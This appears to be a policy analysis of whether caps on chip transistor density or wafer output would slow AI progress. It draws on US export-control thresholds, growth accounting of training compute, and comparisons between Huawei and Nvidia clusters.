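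Nvidia's H200 has the same processor die as the H100 but more memory. It performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832. Dividing that by the die's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 19.4.

The current thresholds date from October 2023, when Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria. The summary of the November 2026 changes in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no change to them. A chip for data centres falls under control if it fits any row:

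| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The density rows deal with small chips. If the law had only the 4,800 limit, a company could replace one H100 with four chips that each had a TPP of 4,000. Because performance density also counts from a TPP of 1,600, those four chips would have to be very large, and therefore expensive, to avoid the limits.

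Here is how some of Nvidia's chips score, calculated from the company's ratings and reported die areas:

| Chip | TPP | Die area, mm² | Performance density | Controlled if sold for data centres? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 1,920 | 815 | 2.4 | No |
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes, upper tier |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes, upper tier |
| H20 (export version of the H100) | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No |
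| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | about 4,700 | 609 | 7.7 | Yes, upper tier |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 60,000 | 1,600–1,700 | 35–38 | Yes, upper tier |

The upper-tier limits are just under the A100's scores. From the V100 to the H100, transistors per square millimetre rose less than fourfold, while performance density rose eightfold.

### Chips redesigned to comply

Nvidia has redesigned its chips for these rules twice. The 2022 version covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia released the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS found that chips outside its limits were nearly as capable of training AI, and in 2023 it dropped the connection test.

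Nvidia's next export chip, the H20, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density of 2.9 is just below the 3.2 threshold. Its large die keeps the density under the limit. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a die of 700 square millimetres, the density would have been 3.4 and the chip would have needed a licence.

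The thresholds did not cover memory speed, so the H20 kept it. The chip can read 4 terabytes per second from memory, compared with about 3.35 for the standard H100. When a language model writes text, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each new word or piece of a word, so memory speed often determines how fast the model writes. The H20 is therefore good for running models, though poor for training them. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. That is about right for arithmetic, but the H200's memory is only 1.2 times as fast.

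Chips like the H20 would complicate a production law that limits performance. The H20 uses the same die as the H100, with much of the circuitry disabled, so an inspector looking at the wafers couldn't tell which product they would become. The law would have to rate each die at its full designed capability, or rely on someone later in the supply chain to confirm that the disabled circuits can't be switched on again.

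### Memory bandwidth

Lawmakers could also limit memory speed directly. BIS controls high-bandwidth memory if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack's footprint. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports that, according to BIS, every stack in production exceeds this limit. The H200's six stacks exceed it by a wide margin. Together they deliver 4.8 terabytes per second, or 800 gigabytes per second each, so each would have to cover 400 square millimetres to comply.

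That control does not apply when the memory is packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. The processor thresholds apply instead, which is why the H20 could keep fast memory. BIS addressed this in January 2026 with a measure called total DRAM bandwidth, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes as the combined data rate between the chip and its DRAM.

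A processor plant can't observe any of this, because the memory comes from other plants and joins the processor during packaging. A designer could comply by replacing the DRAM with SRAM built into the processor die, as the US companies Groq and Cerebras do in their AI chips. SRAM takes up far more silicon for the same capacity, so large models would need many such chips.

### Several dies, stacked dies and whole wafers

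If a limit applied to each die, designers could avoid it by putting several dies in one package. Blackwell Ultra would count as two dies with a TPP of 30,000 each, and the packages that TSMC plans for 2028, with about ten compute dies, could hold about ten times the legal maximum. The US rules prevent this by adding up performance across the whole chip and transistors across the whole package.

A designer can then split the work among packages. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,599 each would be free of control at any density and together slightly outperform an H100 on paper, though in practice they would lose time and energy moving data between packages. The only complete answer is to count all the processing power a user can access, which BIS now does in one setting. Under the November 2026 rule, companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that will give Chinese-headquartered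 firms remote access to more than 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s. Nobody can enforce such a total at the plant, and it makes the density of each chip irrelevant.

How a density limit treats stacked dies depends on which area the law uses. BIS divides a processor's performance by the total area of its logic dies, so stacking two identical dies doubles the TPP but leaves the performance density unchanged. For stacked memory, it divides capacity by the footprint, so each extra layer increases the density. A density limit meant to slow AI would probably need to use the footprint or be paired with a separate rule on packaging. Such a rule could draw on existing US legal language. The Treasury Department's *Advanced packaging* (2024) defines the term as packaging that supports side-by-side or vertical assembly of dies, for example with through-silicon vias or by bonding wafers together.

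A limit on performance density alone could miss powerful chips that are very large. Cerebras makes processors that occupy most of a wafer, with an area of 46,225 square millimetres. A chip of that size could stay below the lowest US density threshold of 1.6 and still have a TPP of nearly 74,000, almost five times the H100's. Designers could also lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon that does little. BIS has blocked the cheapest way of doing this by excluding planar dies from the area used to calculate density, but older dies with fin transistors still count. Because of this exclusion, a chip with only planar transistors has an applicable area of zero, so its density can't be calculated and only the TPP limit can apply.

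### Shorter number formats

The formula includes bit length because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long. A chip that handles 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones scores 4,800 either way. Without this weighting, halving the length of the numbers would seem to double a chip's performance. The weighting reduces the V100's gain over the P100 in performance per square millimetre from ninefold to about 4.5-fold.

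The weighting doesn't fully cancel the advantage of short number formats. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number length, so short formats still give more TPP from the same area of silicon. The effect is milder in Blackwell Ultra, whose faster 4-bit arithmetic gives it a TPP of 60,000, against 40,000 for the original Blackwell.

Developers could also get more out of a legal chip by changing their methods. A chip at the 4,800 limit can perform 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 1,200 trillion at 4 bits, so it would become up to four times as useful if developers learned to do with 4-bit numbers what they now do with 16-bit ones. The formula also ignores sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's AI chips can double their advertised speed this way, and a tight limit would give designers a strong reason to develop the technique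 further.

### Graphics chips and other chips that resemble AI chips

Graphics chips for games do much the same arithmetic as AI chips, so performance alone can't separate them. BIS therefore also considers a chip's purpose. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800. At or above that threshold they are controlled, though lighter procedures may apply.

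Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, scores about 5,300. Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for China, with fewer active circuits and a score of about 4,700. Its performance density of 7.7 is far above the upper-tier threshold, so the same chip would need a licence if Nvidia marketed it for data centres. A buyer can still put many gaming cards in one building. The foundry can't observe how its customer will market a chip, and the customer can change its marketing after the chip has left the plant.

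Physical features would be easier to check. Gaming cards generally use ordinary graphics memory, and BIS's transistor-count rule already treats high-bandwidth memory as a sign of an AI chip. A production law could set a strict limit for processors packaged with high-bandwidth memory and a looser one for the rest. That would spare most phones and games consoles, but the looser limit would also apply to SRAM-based AI chips.

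### Thresholds that move

Lawmakers also have to decide whether the limit should change over time. In the 1990s, US export rules measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996, exporters needed a licence to send a computer rated above 7,000 to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. The government had raised that threshold to 190,000 by early 2002, as ordinary computers kept catching up with it. In 1999, Apple advertised that its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to come under export controls.

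In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) switched to "adjusted peak performance", which counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives more weight to vector processors. BIS set the threshold at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second and had raised it to 29 trillion by 2018. Applications to export computers still had to state their adjusted peak performance in August 2026, according to a copy of the BIS regulations. But AI developers had moved to numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the measure does not count.

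The thresholds for AI chips have also begun to change. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and began deciding case by case. The new TPP threshold is more than four times the old one of 4,800, although chips above 4,800 still need a licence. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,800, falls below the new threshold. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, defended the change by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology".

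Two features of the January rule would be useful in a production limit. First, independent laboratories in the United States must test the chips' performance, so BIS does not have to rely on manufacturers' claims. Second, the easier treatment covers only chips that were on commercial sale in the United States by 13 January 2026, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). Companies therefore gain nothing by designing a new chip to score just under the limit. A production law could permit a closed list of existing designs. Every new design would then need approval, including those for phones and cars if the law covered them.

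Moolenaar proposed a rolling threshold in August 2025. Under it, US companies could sell China chips that were at most slightly better than those Chinese plants could already make in quantity, and the limit would rise as the plants improved. This suits export policy, which aims to keep a lead over a competitor. A worldwide production limit would have no outside competitor whose chips could set the threshold, and it would not slow progress if it rose with the best chips on the market. It would need a fixed ceiling or a timetable that governments had agreed in advance.

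A fixed ceiling on performance would restrict AI less as software improved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a TPP limit of 4,800 would have to drop to 1,600 after one year and about 530 after two just to offset the software improvements. Plants could not change their processes that quickly, so governments would have to ban designs already in production or reduce the number of chips instead.

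## How much of AI's progress depends on denser chips?

AI progress depends on both chips and software, and density is only part of what makes chips better. A growth account splits total growth into factors that multiply together and measures how fast each has grown. It can show how much AI progress would slow if chips stopped getting denser.

### Where training compute comes from

The compute that goes into training a model is the product of four factors:

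training compute = number of chips × performance per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that the training run achieves. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is with logarithms: a factor's share is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the logarithm of the total growth rate. For example, if something grows eightfold because three factors each double, each factor gets a third of the credit.

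Epoch AI publishes most of the available measurements. Its dashboard *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to its *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI also estimates that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year and that utilisation has risen about 1.1-fold a year, though it had utilisation data for only 22 models. The rest of the growth must have come from using more chips.

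| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | about 2× (implied by the other figures) | 44% |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 29% |
| Training time | 1.4× | 21% |
| Utilisation | 1.1× | 6% |
| Training compute | 5× | 100% |

These rates cover different periods, so the shares are rough, but an older Epoch AI analysis that counts the chips directly gives a similar result. In that analysis, the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and speed per chip 1.41-fold, so faster chips account for about 27% of the growth.

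Training time can't keep growing for long. Developers have economic reasons not to let a run last more than about nine months, and on current trends the leading ones will reach that length around 2027. After that, they will need more chips or better ones to keep up the pace.

The growth in training compute can also be split into growth in developers' spending and growth in chip performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66. That accounts for a quarter of the growth in training compute, and spending accounts for the rest. With somewhat older figures of 1.35-fold for performance per dollar and 4.5-fold for compute, the hardware share is a fifth.

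The recent rate may overstate hardware progress, since it comes from a single jump. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell processors. TSMC makes Blackwell on nearly the same process as its predecessor, the H100. By Epoch AI's prices, the original Blackwell offers 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar, and Blackwell Ultra offers 2.33 times. Nvidia mostly did this by putting twice as much silicon in each package and charging less than twice as much. A law that froze the process node in 2022 would have allowed both chips.

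### How much of a chip's speed comes from density

Performance per chip splits further into transistor density, die area, number format and design. People often cite Nvidia's own breakdown as proof that manufacturing hardly matters any more. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), the slides for Nvidia's keynote at the chip engineering conference Hot Chips, shows a thousandfold gain in ten years in the speed at which one chip can run AI models. Manufacturing processes supplied only about 2.5-fold of that gain. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, updated the breakdown a year later in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), counting a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years.

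| Source of the gain | Ten years (2023 version) | Twelve years (2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die size | – | 2× |
| Total | about 1,000× | about 5,000× |

"Complex instructions" are commands that make the chip do a lot of arithmetic at once. Fetching and decoding any instruction uses about 30 picojoules of energy in Dally's example, which is based on an old 45-nanometre process. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times the energy used for the arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies whole matrices has the same overhead but uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, which is the main reason chips have tensor cores.

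In both versions, the process accounts for 13% of the gain in logarithmic terms, or about 10% growth a year. *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 lecture in Singapore in which Dally was still making the argument, now with multi-die packaging listed among the main causes.

This list has two problems as an estimate of what a density limit would do. It gives peak speed for running models, including the gains from 4-bit numbers and the doubling from sparsity, not all of which developers can use in training. More importantly, its process factor can't represent the whole gain from density. Transistors per square millimetre rose about fivefold between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and Blackwell in 2024, which is more than the threefold gain Dally attributes to process over the whole twelve years. Many of the extra transistors went into the matrix circuits that he credits to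 design. If density had stayed at the P100's level, Nvidia could still have invented tensor cores, but it would have had room for far fewer.

A more generous method is to credit density with the full increase in transistors per square millimetre, which was about 1.23-fold a year from the P100 to Blackwell. This probably overstates density's contribution, because a chip also has to stay within its power limit. If transistors get smaller without using less energy, some of them have to sit idle or run slowly. Chip specialists disagree about how close AI processors are to that point. Density probably contributes between 1.10-fold and 1.23-fold a year, and the future rate may well be at or below the bottom of this range, since TSMC's coming nodes add less than 10% a year.

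However, density could account for a larger share of future gains. Shorter number formats were the biggest item on Nvidia's list, and Epoch AI thinks they have little or no room left to shrink now that chips use 8 or 4 bits. Without that item, the manufacturing process's share rises from 13% to about 22%. Dally is more optimistic. In 2024 he expected another tenfold gain in efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement together.

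### Adding software to the account

AI progress depends on both physical compute and how efficiently software uses it. Researchers call the product of the two effective compute. To separate their contributions, Epoch AI places models on a common capability scale and estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that software efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this makes effective compute grow about thirtyfold a year.

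| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth in training compute | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 6× | – | 53% |
| Spending | 3.4× (implied) | 75% | 36% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 25% | 12% |
| – of which density, low estimate | 1.10× | 6% | 3% |
| – of which density, high estimate | 1.23× | 13% | 6% |

With the older hardware figures, chip improvement's share of AI progress drops to about a tenth. With the threefold rate of software progress that Scher and colleagues use, it is 15%, and density's share is 4–8%. So even fairly large errors in the software estimate leave density's share below a tenth.

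*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Chips that improve 1.49-fold a year can explain only a small part of that fall. The rest comes from both better software and changes in AI companies' profit margins, so it doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone.

If chip density were frozen and everything else carried on as before, developers would need about ten days longer on the low estimate, and three and a half weeks longer on the high one, to gain the effective compute they now gain in twelve months. This assumes that software improves just as fast with less compute, which is doubtful.

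### Freezing density compared with freezing output

An output limit would act on a much bigger factor. By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 13 million of those H100-equivalents were sold that year, tripling the total. Sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year.

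Suppose governments had imposed a freeze at that point. Without it, the trend would lead to 137 million H100-equivalents after two years. Estimating the effect of holding constant the number of wafers used for AI chips requires knowing how fast performance per wafer rises. Blackwell Ultra has about 200 times the P100's performance, weighted for the length of the numbers processed, on 2.6 to 2.8 times the silicon, so performance per square millimetre rose about 1.6-fold a year.

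| Limit | Yearly growth in new compute | Total after two years, million H100-equivalents | Compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5× | 137 | 100% |
| Density frozen | 2.0–2.3× | 102–119 | 75–87% |
| Wafers for AI chips frozen | 1.6× | 75 | 55% |
| Both frozen | 1.3–1.5× | 60–68 | 44–49% |

These illustrations leave out any adaptation by developers, such as building larger clusters. Within two years, a freeze on AI wafers would remove nearly half of the compute, while a density freeze would remove an eighth to a quarter.

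The two limits also reinforce each other. Density is a minor source of growth while developers can buy more wafers every year. Once the number of wafers is fixed, developers can grow only by getting more out of each wafer, and density supplies between a fifth and two fifths of the remaining growth. That share would be larger if number formats really can't yield further gains.

How much a wafer cap would slow AI depends largely on which wafers the law counts. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor dies in 2025. A cap on all advanced wafers would therefore have left AI companies free to outbid phone and computer makers for the other 88%. At the growth rates above, AI chips would have needed almost five years to use all of it, although phone makers are unlikely to have given up all their wafers. The same four designers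 used over 90% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, measured by value. A cap on either would have limited AI immediately with little effect on other industries, so capping wafers in general looks like a less precise way to slow AI.

An output limit would slow the leading AI developers later than the averages suggest. Epoch AI thinks the five with the most compute had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI only 10–15%. OpenAI's computing power had been growing fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, so its share was rising. If two companies together start with 20% of the total and their share grows by a third each year, they have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Under an output freeze, the richest developers could keep growing for a while by taking chips that would otherwise have gone to other users.

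### Does better software need more chips?

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, published evidence that supports sceptics of chip limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number.

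About 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed can perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. Those chips provide less than one six-hundredth of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. A worldwide chip shortage would have to become very severe before a rich company couldn't get enough chips for one such run.

The pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, such as Plan A, because small unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. A commenter pointed out that Kaplan said "most" models, so the largest ones may well have used more. That seems right, and it weakens backslashN's conclusion but doesn't refute it.

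Kaplan's correction also casts doubt on the fivefold growth rate for training compute, which relies on outside estimates, but it changes density's share less than one might expect. If the newest models used less compute than Epoch AI assumed, they must have reached their abilities through better software. A lower estimate of compute growth therefore means a higher estimate of software progress, and the total stays about the same.

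But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If a company has half as much compute for research, its software improves 27% more slowly. Tadepalli was responding to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks the figure is below 50%, because a company whose researchers get faster will also buy them more compute, and part of the acceleration comes from that compute. He concludes that this favours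 rules that restrict research compute.

The supporting evidence is thin. The exponents are a modelling choice, although Tadepalli says his main result doesn't depend on them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR itself reports considerable uncertainty.

Still, the formula gives a rough estimate of the indirect effect. If research compute shrank in line with the table above, after two years software would be improving 6–12% more slowly under a density freeze and 24% more slowly under a freeze on AI wafers. By the second year of a density freeze, slower software would then hold back progress about as much as the missing training compute. That would roughly double the delay of ten days to three and a half weeks, but the delay would still be short. Companies could also protect their research by serving fewer customers. How they divide their compute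 is mostly secret, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes it as one of three things that labs should make public.

Software progress may also depend on compute because many algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each input, might save 10% at 10²⁰ operations but make a run four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If that pattern is typical, some of the sixfold software gain comes from bigger runs, and that part would fade if runs stopped growing.

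An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) fits this. Patel and Han trained small models, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, on combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public data collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains amount to about 1.9-fold a year, far below the sixfold estimate for leading models. Possible explanations are that the experiment was run at a smaller scale, that companies keep their best methods and data secret, and that the experiment left out the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training.

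Davidson himself doubts that the effect is large in practice. He argues that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, at roughly their current scale, so their figures contain little of this inflation. He thinks scale-dependence is only a small obstacle to explosive software improvement on a fixed stock of chips. If he is right, neither limit would do much to slow AI systems that improve their own software on existing chips.

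### Chip supply as the bottleneck in 2026

AI companies were already short of chips in 2026. Electricity for data centres was the most common constraint on their growth in 2024 and 2025, but by May 2026 it was chip production, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. TSMC's chief executive said in late 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could make. Utilisation of its 3-nanometre lines, which produce the newest AI chips, rose from about 70% in early 2025 to around 100% or more, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. Customers had booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028.

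Memory was just as scarce. High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and memory chips have hardly become denser in the past decade. Memory makers therefore already face something like a density freeze, and they could meet soaring demand only by building more plants. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025.

CNAS attributes the shortage to cautious investment. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, after losing money on an earlier glut, and a new plant takes two to four years to build. In effect, a few companies had limited output by accident. The result was higher prices, tighter usage limits for customers and, by CNAS's account, hard choices between research and sales. AI kept improving, but the limit was mild and new computing power still more than doubled each year, so this is weak evidence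 of what a real freeze would do.

While chips are the bottleneck, every wafer that a plant doesn't make reduces the compute available to people who want it. If power became the bottleneck again, a modest cut in output might only reduce the number of chips waiting for electricity. An output limit therefore has the most effect in conditions like those of 2026. CNAS expected chip supply to stay tight at least until the end of that year, TSMC's chief executive said supply could meet demand in 2027, and the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the shortage could continue until 2030.

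One critic of chip policy has argued that chip production matters much less than people suppose. The critic's reasoning was that if AI becomes transformative within a few years, decisions about plants will come too late to affect the outcome, and if it takes decades, the countries that use AI best will gain more than the ones that make the chips. Others objected that this leaves out the long period in between, and that restrictions on chips can affect AI models within about two years. The critic conceded that these points should materially change the conclusion and that export controls on chips probably would matter, but still considered the case for production policy unproven.

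Stopping a chip plant is much quicker than building one. Epoch AI estimates that plants make the processor dies for AI chips about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, so an order to cut output would affect buyers in roughly four months. A freeze on density would take longer to have an effect, because the newest AI chips use 3-nanometre processes. If governments froze density at TSMC's current 2-nanometre level, designers could still move from 3 to 2 nanometres before the limit constrained them.

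## Could developers make up for a density limit with more or older chips?

Three hundred chips can do as many operations per second as a hundred chips that are three times as fast, so a developer who couldn't buy denser chips might buy more chips instead. The larger cluster would use more electricity and floor space, and lose more time to moving data and recovering from breakdowns. The Chinese electronics company Huawei builds large clusters this way despite these drawbacks, because US export controls keep it from using the densest manufacturing processes. Its clusters are the best available evidence of how much a density limit would hinder AI developers.

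### One Huawei cluster against one Nvidia rack

In 2025 Huawei introduced the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 of its Ascend 910C processors. Nvidia's nearest equivalent, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 Blackwell processors. The last column of the table scales Huawei's system down to match Nvidia's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The speeds come from *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* (heise online), the power figures from *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Shilov), and the memory ratios from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). The silicon areas are calculated from reported die sizes.

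| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei, scaled to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations/s, quadrillion | 180 | 300 | 180 |
| Processors | 72 | 384 | 230 |
| Power, kW | 145 | 559 | 335 |
| Racks | 1 | 16 | about 10 |
| Processor silicon, mm² | 115,000–122,000 | 511,000 | 306,000 |
| Memory capacity (Nvidia = 1) | 1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Memory bandwidth (Nvidia = 1) | 1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

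For the same performance, Huawei's approach uses 3.2 times as many processors as Nvidia's, about 2.6 times as much silicon and 2.3 times as much power. Patel and colleagues assume a slightly wider power gap, with Huawei using 2.5 times as much energy per operation.

The whole Nvidia rack uses about 0.8 picojoules per operation and the Huawei system about 1.9. Larger transistors take more energy to switch, and spreading a job over more chips means sending more of its data between them. Nvidia's 72 processors are close enough together to be connected with copper cables. Huawei's fill 12 racks, with four more for network switches, and the system needs 6,912 optical transceivers to turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a 256-chip optical system in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive and unreliable and used too much power.

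Each extra processor adds its own memory, so the matched cluster has more total memory bandwidth than the Nvidia rack, although it has less per processor.

Comparing the chips at 16 bits understates Huawei's disadvantage. Blackwell runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, while the 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit floating-point format that some developers now use in training. A developer who would use that format on Nvidia's rack but had to use 16 bits on Huawei's processors would need about 460 of them to match the rack. They would draw about 670 kilowatts, 4.6 times as much power as Nvidia's rack.

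### Delays and breakdowns

Each processor in the Nvidia rack can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, and each Ascend 910C can send 400, according to Epoch AI. Relative to its computing speed, the Ascend has the faster link. But a network in which every chip can reach every other at full speed gets harder to build as the number of chips grows. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips and no longer has such a network. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, so data for a distant chip has to cross several shared links. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much this reduces speed.

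For now, such delays make large training runs more expensive but not impossible. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that data movement will limit training beyond about 2×10²⁸ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than 1/200 of that amount. A cluster of slower chips would probably reach the limit at fewer operations.

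More chips also mean more breakdowns. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 processors, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days, according to 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. That is about eight stops a day, and 3.2 times as many equally reliable chips would have raised the rate to roughly one an hour.

Developers can train large models on older chips, but not easily. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after even Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips and says it never had to return to an earlier saved state. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) infers from the chips' small memory that they were probably similar to the Ascend 910B,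 which is older than the 910C. He estimates that the run took 10²⁵ operations and about 33 days. The run shows that old chips can train large models, but it is weaker evidence that they can train leading ones, because LongCat is competent but well short of the best.

### The comparison in late 2026

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, performs 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300, a version of Blackwell Ultra. A full SuperPoD would therefore match about 1,200 B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks, but would fill 128 racks, not counting the network switches. Huawei showed a 1,024-chip version in the summer of 2026 and planned to ship the full system by the end of the year.

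The number of weaker chips needed to replace a stronger one depends on the task. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does as much training as eight to ten Ascends, but generates text only about three times as fast as an Ascend 950DT, the variant with faster memory. Text generation depends more on memory speed, and the GB300's memory is about twice as fast. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports the developer MiniMax's claim that its model generates as much text per 950DT as rival models do per GB300. Because the models differ, the claim is mainly evidence of how far developers can adapt a model to a weaker chip.

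Estimates of energy use differ in the same way. Cunningham thinks the 950DT uses about as much energy as the GB300 for each piece of text it generates. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects the power and capacity of a future building filled with 950DTs, and those figures imply roughly four times the power of the GB200 rack for the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic.

Density explains only part of Huawei's disadvantage. The Ascend 950 has about 800 square millimetres of processor silicon, half as much as the B300, probably because Huawei's manufacturer gets too many defects on larger dies. This difference in area accounts for a factor of two in the nearly sevenfold gap between the chips. The rest comes from differences in density, circuit design, clock speed and power supply. Under a density limit, Nvidia could still use full-size dies and keep its designs and software, so its customers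 would probably be at a smaller disadvantage than Huawei's are.

Huawei's plans also suggest that a density limit would be weak. The company intends to quadruple performance per chip by 2028, when its manufacturing process will probably be only about 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. From 2030 Huawei also plans to stack the processor dies in its AI chips. That will be difficult. Epoch AI calculates that a defect rate that leaves 70% of phone chips working would leave only about 1% of two-layer stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies working.

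A developer can also accept a longer training run. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to train a model on the scale of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese system, while 50,000 GB300s would need five. At the same rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take the Ascends about 200 days, which is still within the nine months that Epoch AI considers the economic limit. The slowdown would be more serious for research, since the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model.

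### Who can afford the penalty?

Electricity is a small part of the cost. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 190 kilowatts in the matched cluster would cost about $170,000 a year, while 72 B300s cost around $2.9 million at the price Epoch AI uses.

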